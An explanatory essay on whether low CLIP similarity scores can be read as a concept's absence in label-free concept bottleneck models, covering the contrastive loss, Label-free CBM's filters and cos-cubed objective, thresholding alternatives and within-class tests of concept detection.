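# Negation in CLIP-style models and the reading of low scores as absence in label-free concept bottlenecks

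## Image-text similarity scores and concept bottlenecks

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A CLIP-style model computes a single similarity score for any image and text, which should be higher the better the text fits the image. Because the text can be anything, researchers have used these scores for tasks that previously needed hand-made labels. One is building a concept bottleneck, an image classifier that first scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone.

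*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a bottleneck built without human concept labels. Its concept scores come from a layer that sits on top of a separate image network and is trained to follow CLIP's similarity scores. The paper charts the reasons for one correct decision, "Red headed Woodpecker". The concept "a red head" contributed most. A low score for "a rosy breast" also counted in favour of the woodpecker, and Oikarinen and colleagues took it to mean that no rosy breast was present. The red-headed woodpecker does have a white breast, but the score only imitates CLIP's measure of how well the image matches the phrase "a rosy breast". Inferring from a low score that the bird has no rosy breast needs separate justification.

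### How an image and a text become one number

The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Radford and colleagues used two standard designs for this encoder, a convolutional network (ResNet) and a Vision Transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of small patches. Their text encoder is a Transformer that processes the text as a sequence of word fragments, and its internal state at the end-of-text marker represents the whole sentence. A linear layer then maps each encoder's result into a shared space, and the model scales each vector to length 1.

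The whole photograph thus becomes one vector of a few hundred numbers, to which the head, the breast, the tree trunk and the light all contribute. The text also becomes one vector, so the word "no" in "no red head" can matter only by changing the vector to which "red" and "head" also contribute.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the similarity score of an image $I$ and a text $T$ as

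$$S(I,T) = \langle M_{\text{img}}(I), M_{\text{text}}(T) \rangle,$$

where $M_{\text{img}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. For vectors of length 1 the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is tempting to take 0 as "none of this in the picture". The geometry gives no warrant for that. A right angle between two vectors is a fact about the shared space, and what it says about the bird depends on how training arranged that space.

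CLIP became well known for classifying photographs without further training, a use that doesn't require deciding whether a low score means absence. One encodes the name of every candidate class and picks the name with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Given a photograph of a teapot and two hundred bird names, this method would still pick a species of bird, because it always picks the highest-scoring name.

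### Why the training loss sets no level for "absent"

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried having the model predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its caption as a whole. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are correct. Their batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion pairings.

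The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, appears in Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, in a form equivalent to this:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,S(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,S(I_i,T_j)}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,S(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,S(I_j,T_i)}}\right)$$

The left fraction compares an image's score with its own caption to its scores with all the captions in the batch. The right fraction does the same for a caption and all the images. The learned multiplier $t$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the fractions. As the score of the correct pair rises above those of the incorrect pairs, each fraction approaches 1 and its contribution to the loss approaches 0.

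Adding the same constant $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by $e^{tc}$, and this factor cancels. For example, if the woodpecker's own caption scores 0.30 and the only other caption in the batch scores 0.20, the left-hand fraction is about 0.99995 at $t = 100$, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed for the multiplier. Scores of 0.10 and 0.00 give the same fraction. The loss therefore depends only on the differences between scores. A trained model's scores settle in some range, but nothing in the loss ties any value in that range to absence.

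During training, the wrong captions for an image are the captions of the other pictures in the batch. Zhai and colleagues point out that the method assumes these captions are unrelated to the image, and they call the assumption "noisy and imperfect". A caption such as "a bird on a tree trunk", written for another photograph, counts as wrong for the woodpecker picture even though it describes that picture accurately. The woodpecker's own caption may never mention the breast. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the training signal as one that "relies solely on pairwise identity matching", and the loss has no term for whether a given part is visible.

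Zhai and colleagues proposed a different loss, used in the SigLIP family of models, that does fix the level of the scores. It treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question and models the probability that image and caption belong together as $\sigma(t\,S(I,T) + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $b$ is a learned offset. The probability passes one half where $S = -b/t$, and a constant added to every score no longer cancels. But this threshold separates texts that came with the picture from texts that came with another one. Few people caption a photograph "a rosy breast", so a picture of a bird with a clearly visible rosy breast could still fall below the threshold for those words.

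Getting a yes-or-no answer from CLIP scores therefore requires adding a cutoff. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) describes one way to do this when marking the pieces of a three-dimensional scene that match a requested word. If there is only one word, picking the highest-scoring word cannot reject the background, because that word is always picked. The method first corrects each word's baseline by subtracting half the average of its 1,000 highest similarities in the scene. It then subtracts the best corrected score among a bank of reference words, and accepts a piece only if the remaining margin reaches a threshold. The threshold is specific to one dataset and one set of image features, so a "no" depends on choices made outside CLIP's training.

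### Concept bottlenecks and the price of labels

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the concept bottleneck its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The classifier is a composition $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps an image $x$ to $k$ concept values and $f$ maps those values to the class. It is called a bottleneck because the image can affect the prediction only through the $k$ values. In their medical example, the image is a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the output is a grade of arthritis.

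The design is meant to let a person inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it and correct any concept value that is wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that one value, and $f$ computes a new grade. Both uses depend on each value measuring the concept it is named after. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, explain what happens when a value measures something else. If the score for "curved beak" follows other cues to the species, $f$ learns to use it as evidence of species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score then gives $f$ a value with a different meaning from the one it had in training.

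To train $g$, Koh and colleagues needed concept values for every training image, which they list as a drawback. For CUB, the standard bird dataset, Wah, Branson and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer 28 questions about each of 11,788 photographs, as they describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. This yielded 312 yes-or-no attributes per image, or about 3.7 million values. The quality is still uneven, because each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly "red" where another would call it "rufous". Medical images need radiologists instead of crowdworkers. Adding a new concept later requires labelling every image for it.

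Similarity scores remove the need to label concepts by hand. One writes the concept as a short text, encodes it and computes $S(I,T)$ for every training image. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe CLIP as a free source of concepts in this sense. Oikarinen and colleagues scaled the idea to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They used a language model to propose the concepts and a layer trained to match the pattern of CLIP's scores.

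The exchange changes the kind of number that enters the bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a work on benchmarks for concept bottlenecks, defines a concept detector as a function that predicts the probability that the concept is present. If such a detector gives 0.02 for "a rosy breast", anyone can check that value by counting, since about two in a hundred images with that value should show a rosy breast. A cosine of 0.02 is not a probability and can't be checked this way. It might be high or low for that phrase, and one can only tell by comparing it with the scores for other images or other texts.

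### Present, absent and unknown

A concept that is not visible in an image may be absent or unknown. If the woodpecker faces the camera and its breast is plainly white, a rosy breast is absent. If the bird clings to the far side of the trunk with only its head showing, the photograph does not show the colour of its breast, so "a rosy breast" should be marked unknown. The red head is present in both pictures. A species guide would fill the gap in the second, since red-headed woodpeckers do not have rosy breasts, but a concept score is meant to reflect what the image shows, even when the species is known.

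The original CUB labels distinguish attributes that are absent from those that are not visible. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the worker recorded whether each attribute was present or absent and added a certainty score from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). Later processing often drops this distinction. Koh and colleagues replaced the individual labels with a majority vote over each species, so a wing colour typical of the species counts as present even in a photograph that hides the wing. When they simulated human corrections, however, they set every concept not visible in the image to 0, the same value as for an absent one. In their knee data, radiologists had assessed findings such as bone spurs only in participants who had shown signs of arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zero for everyone else, so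 a zero in these data can mean either that a radiologist found nothing or that no radiologist made the assessment.

People usually establish that a feature is absent by seeing another in its place, such as a plain white breast instead of a rosy one. The score for "a rosy breast" on its own involves no such comparison and has no separate value for unknown. It can be low because the breast is white, because the breast is out of view, or because the breast is rosy but takes up very little of the picture. It can also be high when no rosy breast is visible but the rest of the scene suggests one. Kazmierczak and colleagues use the term "concept hallucination" for scores that follow context rather than what is visible.

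### Two separate questions

Whether to trust a CLIP-style model's output as evidence that something is absent depends on two questions, which are easy to confuse because both involve the word "not".

One question is whether the text encoder distinguishes "a red head" from "no red head". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) ask this about "a dog" and "no dog", and they call a model's tendency to ignore words such as "no" affirmation bias. This matters to anyone who types a negated text, for instance to search an archive for woodpeckers without red heads.

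The other question is whether a low score for "a red head" is enough evidence to conclude that the image contains no red head. This question involves no negated text. The answer depends on whether scores for the affirmative prompt, the text that names the concept as present, separate images with the concept from images without it, and on whether anyone has found the threshold that separates them.

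A model can fail at negation and still give low scores that are reliable evidence of absence, and the reverse is also possible. A text encoder might ignore "no", so that "no red head" and "a red head" get the same vector. If every photograph with a visible red head still scores above 0.25 for "a red head", and every photograph without one scores below, then a low score is excellent evidence that no red head is visible, and the failure with "no" doesn't affect anyone who leaves the word out of their prompts. Another model's text encoder might place the two phrases far apart, while its image encoder gives a woodpecker with a hidden head the same vector as one with its head in full view. The score depends on the photograph only through its vector, so any text, negated or not, scores the two photographs identically, however well the text encoder handles "no".

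Oikarinen and colleagues use only affirmative prompts in their bottleneck. They gave the text encoder "a rosy breast", never "no rosy breast", and added the word NOT afterwards, when they labelled a below-average score for display. Affirmation bias therefore cannot have distorted that score, and an encoder that handled "no" perfectly would not, for that reason alone, make the label more trustworthy. The claim that the woodpecker has no rosy breast depends entirely on how strongly a low score for "a rosy breast" indicates that the feature is absent.

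## How a label-free bottleneck turns a low score into "NOT concept"

The woodpecker explanation comes from Label-free CBM, the method that gave label-free concept bottlenecks their name. Earlier "post-hoc" bottlenecks could use CLIP in place of concept labels, but only when CLIP's own image encoder supplied the image features. Oikarinen and colleagues removed that restriction. Their method keeps the feature extractor (the backbone) of any trained image classifier and adds a concept layer and a new final layer. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2026) also avoids labels but drops CLIP, and it compares its results with those of bottlenecks that use CLIP.

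### Making the list of concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues generated the concepts with the language model GPT-3. For each class, they asked it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each request included two worked examples. Given example lists for "goldfish" and "beerglass", GPT-3 listed a mask and breathing apparatus, a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank as features of a scuba diver. For the bird dataset CUB, they used only the request for important features.

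No images have been used so far. The list contains things usually associated with a class. Because GPT-3 was also asked for things seen around the class, the list includes objects that many photographs of it won't show. Five filters then shorten the list. The counts in brackets are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts.

1. Delete concepts longer than 30 characters (174 left).
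2. Delete concepts whose text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85, so that "a cat" cannot serve as the explanation for "cat" (164 left). The measure combines CLIP's text encoder with a separate sentence encoder.
3. Delete concepts whose similarity to another concept on the list exceeds 0.9 (154 left).
4. Delete concepts that seem not to occur in the training images. The test is the average of a concept's five highest CLIP scores, with a cut-off of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365 (147 left).
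5. After training the concept layer, delete concepts for which the layer follows CLIP's scores too loosely, with a similarity below 0.45 on validation images (142 left).

The fourth filter already treats a low score as absence from the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10 it deleted "legs" and "long legs", although the classes include cats, dogs, deer and horses. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that they had to lower the cut-off for CIFAR because CLIP gives low-resolution images lower scores, and that larger datasets tend to have higher top-five averages. The score therefore depends on image quality and the number of images as well as the concept.

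Such mistakes do not show up in classification accuracy. On ImageNet the model reached 71.89% with all five filters and 71.92% without the fourth. A bottleneck can classify equally well with a list that wrongly leaves out concepts, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what its concept scores mean.

### Training the concept layer

The next step is to compute CLIP's score for every training image and every remaining concept. The results form a matrix $P$ with entries

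$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_j),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x_i$ is an image and $t_j$ is a concept. The column for "a rosy breast" holds one score for each of about 5,900 training photographs of birds.

These scores are the training target for the concept layer, which computes $f_c(x) = W_c f(x)$ from the backbone's features $f(x)$. For CUB, the backbone was a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the 200 bird species, so the activation for "a rosy breast" is a weighted sum of features learned for that task.

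Let $q_j$ be the list of the layer's activations for concept $j$ over all training images. Training adjusts $W_c$ to maximise, summed over concepts, the similarity

$$\text{sim}_j = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert_2\,\lVert \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}\rVert_2}.$$

The bar means that each list has been standardised (shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The exponent cubes each number separately, and the fraction is the cosine between the two cubed lists. Oikarinen and colleagues call the measure "cos cubed". Because both lists are standardised first, the absolute level of CLIP's scores has no effect on the layer's training. A column with values between 0.10 and 0.15 trains it exactly as a column with the same pattern between 0.25 and 0.30 would.

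The cube is meant to make the measure more sensitive to images that score highly. Oikarinen and colleagues compared similarity measures by using each one to name the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct names are known. Averaged over four sets of images, the plain cosine picked the right name for 10% of the neurons and the cubed version for 63%. This test shows how well a measure identifies what strongly activates a neuron, but it gives no information about the low end of the scale.

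### What the cube does to images without the concept

Suppose CLIP were a perfect detector that scored every image with a concept 1 and every other image 0. If a share $p$ of the images has the concept, the scores have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After standardisation, images with the concept score $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and images without it score $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

| Share of images with the concept | Standardised score, present | Standardised score, absent | Cubed, present | Cubed, absent |
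|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +7 | −0.14 | +343 | −0.003 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 98% | +0.14 | −7 | +0.003 | −343 |

With perfect scores, images with the concept always come out positive and images without it negative. The cube, however, changes how much each image influences the training. For a concept in 2% of the images, the target for an image with the concept is more than 100,000 times as large in magnitude as the target for an image without it. For a concept in half of the images, the cube changes nothing. For a concept in 98% of them, the training depends almost entirely on the few images that lack it.

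Most concepts on a list written for hundreds of classes will be rare, so the first row matters most. If 20 of 1,000 images have the concept, a concept layer might separate those 20 clearly but split the other 980 into two equal groups by something irrelevant, such as the background. After standardisation, the images with the concept are at +5.0, one group without it is at +0.6 and the other is at −0.8. The cos-cubed similarity to the perfect scores is still 0.9997. Training on this objective would therefore change almost nothing, although half of the images without the concept have positive activations. The objective does penalise a large false alarm, because one big activation in the wrong place adds a great deal to the length of the cubed list.

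Missed concepts are a more serious problem for claims of absence. Suppose the layer responds to only 5 of the 20 images with the concept and gives the other 15 the same activation as the 980 images without it. The similarity is then 0.50, which passes the fifth filter's cut-off of 0.45. All 15 missed images have a negative activation, so an explanation could present the concept as absent in three quarters of the images that contain it.

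Real CLIP scores are continuous. If a concept's scores form a symmetrical bell curve, the cube gives the lowest scores as much weight as the highest, so the layer also learns to reproduce the low end. For those low scores, it learns CLIP's ordering of the images, regardless of what produced that ordering.

### The sparse final layer

Once the concept layer is fixed, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each activation on the training images. They then train a linear layer with weights $W_F$ and offsets $b_F$ to predict the class $y_i$:

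$$\min_{W_F,\,b_F}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{ce}\big(W_F f_c(x_i)+b_F,\; y_i\big)+\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\tfrac12\lVert W_F\rVert_F+\alpha\lVert W_F\rVert_{1,1}\Big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The bracket penalises large weights. Its second part, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. With $\alpha = 0.99$, that part dominates. Oikarinen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, which keeps an explanation short enough to read. The CUB model has 211 concepts in all.

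A concept's contribution to a class is its weight for that class times its standardised activation in the image. The class score is the sum of these contributions plus the offset. A standardised activation of 0 is the average over the training images and contributes nothing, so each contribution depends on how far the image's activation is from that average.

### Two uses of "NOT"

Oikarinen and colleagues print "NOT concept" in two kinds of diagram, with different meanings.

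One kind of diagram shows the weights that lead into a class, with "NOT" marking a negative weight. The diagrams for the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" include "NOT a tail", which means a high activation for "a tail" counts against "automobile". This describes the model's rule for the class, not the contents of any photograph.

The other kind explains a single decision and uses "NOT" to mark a negative activation. In the woodpecker example, the low value for "a rosy breast" raised the model's confidence, so the concept's weight for "Red headed Woodpecker" must also be negative, because a negative activation contributes positively only when multiplied by a negative weight. For example, a weight of −0.4 and an activation of −0.5 give a contribution of +0.2. The model has computed only that the photograph's activation for "a rosy breast" is below the average for the training birds.

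A concept with a negative activation and a positive weight also appears with "NOT", and it lowers the class score. A reader who sees "NOT" beside a bar therefore has to check which kind of diagram it is and, if the diagram explains a single decision, which direction the bar points.

Oikarinen and colleagues asked people to judge their concepts in two tasks, but both tested only claims that something is present and left out the "NOT" items. In the first, crowdworkers saw the ten images that most strongly activated each of the ImageNet model's 4,505 concept neurons and rated how well the concept described them. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for ordinary neurons with automatically chosen descriptions. In the second, workers compared explanations of single decisions and preferred the bottleneck's to a standard network's about 64% of the time. To avoid confusion, these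 explanations listed only concepts with a positive activation and a positive weight.

### Below average and absent

Suppose the concept layer copies CLIP exactly and CLIP is a good but imperfect detector. Images that contain the concept have a mean score of 0.25, images without it have a mean score of 0.20, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. A cut-off at the midpoint, 0.225, would classify 89% of each group correctly. The "NOT" display in effect uses the mean of all the scores as its cut-off instead, and that mean changes with the share of images that contain the concept.

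If half of the images have the concept, the mean is 0.225, and 89% of the images below it lack the concept. If 98% have it, as might be true of "a beak" in a set of bird photographs, the mean rises to 0.249. Nearly half of the images with a beak then fall below the mean and get a negative activation, and only about 4% of the images with a negative activation lack a beak. If 2% have the concept, the mean is 0.201 and almost every image below it lacks the concept, but printing "NOT" under every image would also be right 98% of the time.

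The diagrams show only the largest contributions, which tend to come from activations far from the average. For common concepts this helps, because a value far below the mean is better evidence of absence than one just below it. For rare concepts, a value that low is harder to interpret. In the perfect case above, an image without a rare concept has an activation of −0.14, so an activation of −1.5 must reflect some difference among images that nearly all lack the concept. Rosy breasts are probably rare among the 200 species in CUB. If so, a strongly negative value for the woodpecker would mostly distinguish it from other birds without rosy breasts, perhaps by colour or by how closely related species look. The arithmetic shows that a negative sign isn't enough to establish absence, so whether low scores track absence in real data has to be measured.

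### Setting "a hat" to zero

The same choice of zero affects manual corrections. In one ImageNet example, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, with an activation of 2.70 for "a hat". When Oikarinen and colleagues changed that activation to 0, the model correctly predicted "strainer".

The caption does not give the scale of these numbers, but they are probably standardised, because the paper uses standardised values to explain single decisions and ranks activations after normalisation in its instructions for editing the model. If so, the strainer scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average for "a hat", and the correction lowered its score to the average. Zero would not mean "no hat" on the unstandardised scale either. The training objective standardises the activations before comparing them, so it does not make a raw activation of zero correspond to images without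 hats.

Setting an absent concept to 0 works roughly as intended when the concept is rare. If 2% of the images show a hat, absence is at −0.14 in the idealised case, which is close to 0. For a concept in 98% of the images, absence is at −7 and presence at +0.14. If "a beak" is such a concept, someone who sets it to 0 because the photograph shows no beak gives the final layer a value close to that of a visible beak. A better correction would use the typical activation of images that lack the concept, but finding that value requires images labelled for the concept.

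### Other ways to read the score

The "NOT" in an explanation depends on standardisation, a step that a bottleneck can omit. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) writes the basic CLIP bottleneck as a linear layer on the raw similarities, $Y = SW^{\top}$, where $S$ holds the scores and $W$ the weights. No value in such a layer stands for absence, so a score of 0.20 is only a smaller input than one of 0.25.

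As long as the layer also has an offset, it can make exactly the same predictions as one that uses standardised scores. For a raw score $s$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$w\,\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{w}{\sigma}\,s - \frac{w\mu}{\sigma},$$

so a different weight and a different offset make up for the change of scale. The predictions stay the same while the explanation changes, since a positive raw score never appears as "NOT". Other choices of zero would give the word other meanings. For heatmaps that show where in an image a concept is active, Ozdemir (2026) subtracts the average over concepts instead of the average over images. A negative value then means that a patch of the image fits this concept less well than it fits the other concepts on the list.

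A stricter approach is to turn each score into a yes or a no. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for chest X-rays that came with a diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but no concept labels. They adapted the recipe of Oikarinen and colleagues, using GPT-4o to list the concepts and a CLIP-style model trained on medical images to compute the scores. They then applied 2-means clustering, which splits the scores into two groups so that scores lie as close as possible to their own group's mean. This gives every image a 1 or a 0 for each concept.

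Clustering always finds two groups, even when no image has the concept or every image does. If none has it and the scores form a bell curve, the split falls in the middle and half the images are labeled positive. Rare concepts are also difficult. If 2% of images have the concept and the other scores form a bell curve, a rough calculation shows that clustering isolates the 2% only when their scores are about six and a half standard deviations above the rest. In the earlier example the gap was two and a half, so the method would split the large group instead and mark nearly half of the images without the concept as having it.

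Such errors are hard to notice later because these zeros and ones become the training labels. De Felice and colleagues report an average accuracy of 74.7% on the X-rays for the diagnosis and the concepts together. The dataset included the diagnoses, but the only available reference for the concepts was the output of the clustering, so a model that reproduced a badly placed split would look accurate by this measure.

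Statistical modelling of the scores promises a less arbitrary boundary. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-QDA*, plotted CLIP's scores for "Pointy-eared" on photographs of cats and cars and found two humps. They read the lower one as images without pointy ears and the higher one as images with them. They then modelled the scores as a mixture of Gaussians, that is, a sum of bell curves. In the model, however, each bell curve belongs to a class:

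$$z \sim \mathcal N(m_c, V_c) \quad \text{for images of class } c,$$

where $z$ is the list of an image's concept scores, and $m_c$ and $V_c$ are the mean and covariance of the scores in that class. The lower hump is the curve for cars. It coincides with "no pointy ears" only because no car has them and nearly every cat does, and a cat whose ears are out of the picture still belongs to the curve for cats.

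The model has difficulty when a concept varies within a class. Aeroplanes may have one door, several or none, and their scores for "Multi-doored" don't follow a single bell curve. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the concept. This matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular aeroplane has several doors, because the model has no separate curves for aeroplanes that do and aeroplanes that don't. The bell-curve assumption also fits worse as the number of concepts grows. With about 5,000 concepts on ImageNet, the classifier reached 60% accuracy, against 81% for a linear layer.

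*CLIP-QDA* also treats a score as absence when testing whether an explanation has found the important concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues "nullify" a concept by setting its score to the average across classes, arguing that the absence of an important concept should hurt performance. As with the hat, an average score stands for the concept's removal. For "Pointy-eared", that average lies between the two humps, at a value typical of neither cats nor cars.

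As a last alternative, Panousis and colleagues supplement the similarity scores with a learned switch that turns each concept on or off in each image. A linear layer and a logistic function turn the image vector into a probability that the concept is active. If the probability exceeds 0.05, the concept counts as active; otherwise the model multiplies its score by zero. They apply the switch to the whole image, with class names as the concepts, and to 16 patches, with detailed attributes such as a bird's colours. An attribute can be active only if it belongs to an active class name.

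Panousis and colleagues describe the active concepts as those present in the image, but they define the indicator as showing whether a concept needs to be considered for the task. The training fits the second description, because it rewards correct classification and few active indicators and uses no labels for presence. The model can switch off a clearly visible feature that doesn't help tell the classes apart, and it can also switch off an attribute because it has ruled out the species the attribute belongs to. A concept that is off contributes nothing to the prediction, so a missing rosy breast could never count toward "Red headed Woodpecker" in this model.

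Panousis and colleagues compared the indicators with CUB's attribute labels for individual images. The two agreed on 81% of the attributes, but the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes positive in both lists divided by the number positive in at least one, was only 17.6%. For a typical image with 312 attributes, these figures imply roughly 13 shared positives, 59 disagreements and 240 shared zeros. They warn that the 81% figure is misleading, since a model that marks most concepts as irrelevant will score well on that measure. The Jaccard index corrects for this by leaving out the shared zeros. However, it was designed to judge the detection of concepts that are present, and it counts missed features and wrongly activated ones together, so it can't show how often a feature marked zero is visible in the image.

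### Where unknown status could go

None of these methods has a separate value for "unknown". If the woodpecker's breast is hidden behind the trunk, clustering still assigns a 0 or a 1, and the Gaussian model still uses the score as evidence about the species. A linear layer weights the score the same way whether or not the breast is visible, and standardising the scores doesn't change this.

A mixture fitted to presence instead of class would get closer. With one bell curve for images that have the concept and one for images that don't, it could give the probability that the concept is present, and a probability near one half would mean that the score is inconclusive. In the example with means of 0.20 and 0.25, a score of 0.225 gives a probability of one half if the concept is in half of the images, but only 2% if it is in 2% of them. However, a hidden part may not produce an inconclusive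 score. If a photograph doesn't show a bird's breast, its score for "a rosy breast" may be very low, and the mixture would then give a high probability that the concept is absent.

In Label-free CBM, a standardised activation of 0 could represent unknown status, because it adds nothing to any class score and so leaves the concept out of the decision. Oikarinen and colleagues' correction of "a hat" made the model disregard hats in this way, which was enough to fix the prediction. An auditor could do the same for the hidden breast, but would have to notice that it is hidden, because the model computes its activation for "a rosy breast" in the same way whether or not the breast is in view.

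## Testing whether a low score shows absence

An auditor can measure whether low scores go with absence in real photographs. This requires photographs that a person has checked for the concept, so that the auditor can compare the scores of those that show it with the scores of those that don't. The result depends on which photographs are compared. Suppose the concept is "long pointed beak", every photograph that shows one is of a woodpecker, and every photograph that doesn't is of a warbler. Any score that is higher for woodpeckers than for warblers will pass this test, even if covering the beak wouldn't change the score.

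### A comparison within one class

A better test compares photographs within one class. The auditor takes a class that normally has the concept, such as woodpeckers, and separates the photographs that show it from those that don't, for instance because the bird has hidden its beak by turning its head away. The auditor also scores photographs of a class without the concept, such as warblers. If the score tracks the beak, the woodpeckers with no visible beak should score about as low as the warblers. If it tracks the species, they should score about as high as the other woodpeckers.

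A convenient measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Deciding whether a single photograph contains the concept requires a cut-off, which the AUC does not use. Sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that score above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of images without the concept that score below it.

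The test should use the number that enters the bottleneck. In Label-free CBM, that number is the concept layer's activation, so a result for CLIP's scores may not apply to it.

### Results for birds, monuments and everyday objects

Kazmierczak and colleagues ran this test on CLIP's similarity scores. They chose sets of two classes and one concept, where the concept belongs to class $c_1$ and never occurs in class $c_2$. One set for CUB was the red-headed woodpecker, the bay-breasted warbler and "long pointed beak", and one for ImageNet was the tiger cat, the gondola and "tail". They used ten sets each for CUB and ImageNet and nine for MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch". For each set they drew images at random and repeated the draw ten times.

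| Dataset | $c_1$, concept visible | $c_1$, concept not visible | $c_2$, no concept | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The first three columns of numbers are average scores, apparently cosines multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the concept had a higher average than the group with it. A score unrelated to the concept would give a failure rate of about 0.50, which is the result on CUB. On the other two datasets, the group with the concept had the higher average in six comparisons out of ten, by average margins of only 0.07 and 0.17 points.

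Class made a much larger difference than visibility. On ImageNet, images of $c_1$ that didn't show the concept still scored 4.36 points above images of $c_2$, about 25 times the effect of visibility. This is concept hallucination. For example, the score for "tail" is high because the picture contains a cat, whether or not the tail is in the frame.

Concept hallucination can also produce false claims of absence. If the score for "tail" depends on the kind of scene, a photograph of a cat on a gondola could get a low score even though the tail is plainly visible. The test includes no such images, because the concept never occurs in $c_2$ by design. Images that show the concept in an unusual setting would be the most informative addition for an auditor who wants to know when "absent" is wrong.

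### How a mixed test set hides the failure

The CUB figures show how a test can give good results even when a low score doesn't show absence. Alongside their averages, Kazmierczak and colleagues report spreads of 1.74 for the first group and 2.06 for the third. If these spreads describe individual photographs and the scores are normally distributed, a random bird of $c_1$ with a visible concept outscores a random bird of $c_2$ about 85% of the time. Within $c_1$, however, they measured an AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

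Suppose an auditor collects 120 photographs without the concept, 100 from other species and 20 from the same species. The overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by size, $(100 \times 0.85 + 20 \times 0.485)/120 \approx 0.79$. This result comes entirely from telling species apart, though it could be mistaken for respectable detection of the concept. If the labels gave every photograph of a species the same concepts, the 20 same-species photographs, which are the informative ones, would disappear from the comparison and the AUC would rise to 0.85.

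### Close-ups, hidden parts and labels

Kazmierczak and colleagues note that their comparison is flawed because close-ups are much more common among photographs that don't show the concept. A close-up of a bird's head, for example, leaves out the tail. Close-ups tend to raise the score, so they may hide a real drop caused by the missing part. Some of the failures may therefore be due to framing rather than an inability to detect the concept. An auditor could reduce the problem by comparing photographs in which the bird fills a similar share of the frame.

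The flaw matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust low scores. In real photographs, too, parts are often missing because the photographer moved in close. If closeness raises the score enough to cancel the effect of the missing part, low scores will be a poor sign of absence in those pictures.

The test also combines two kinds of missing concept. Every red-headed woodpecker has a beak, so if a photograph doesn't show one, the beak is hidden or outside the frame. Comparing photographs within the species therefore compares "present" with "unknown". Other concepts, such as a particular kind of arch on baroque buildings, can be present in one member of a class and truly absent from another. To defend the word "absent", an auditor needs photographs missing the second kind of concept and should count them separately.

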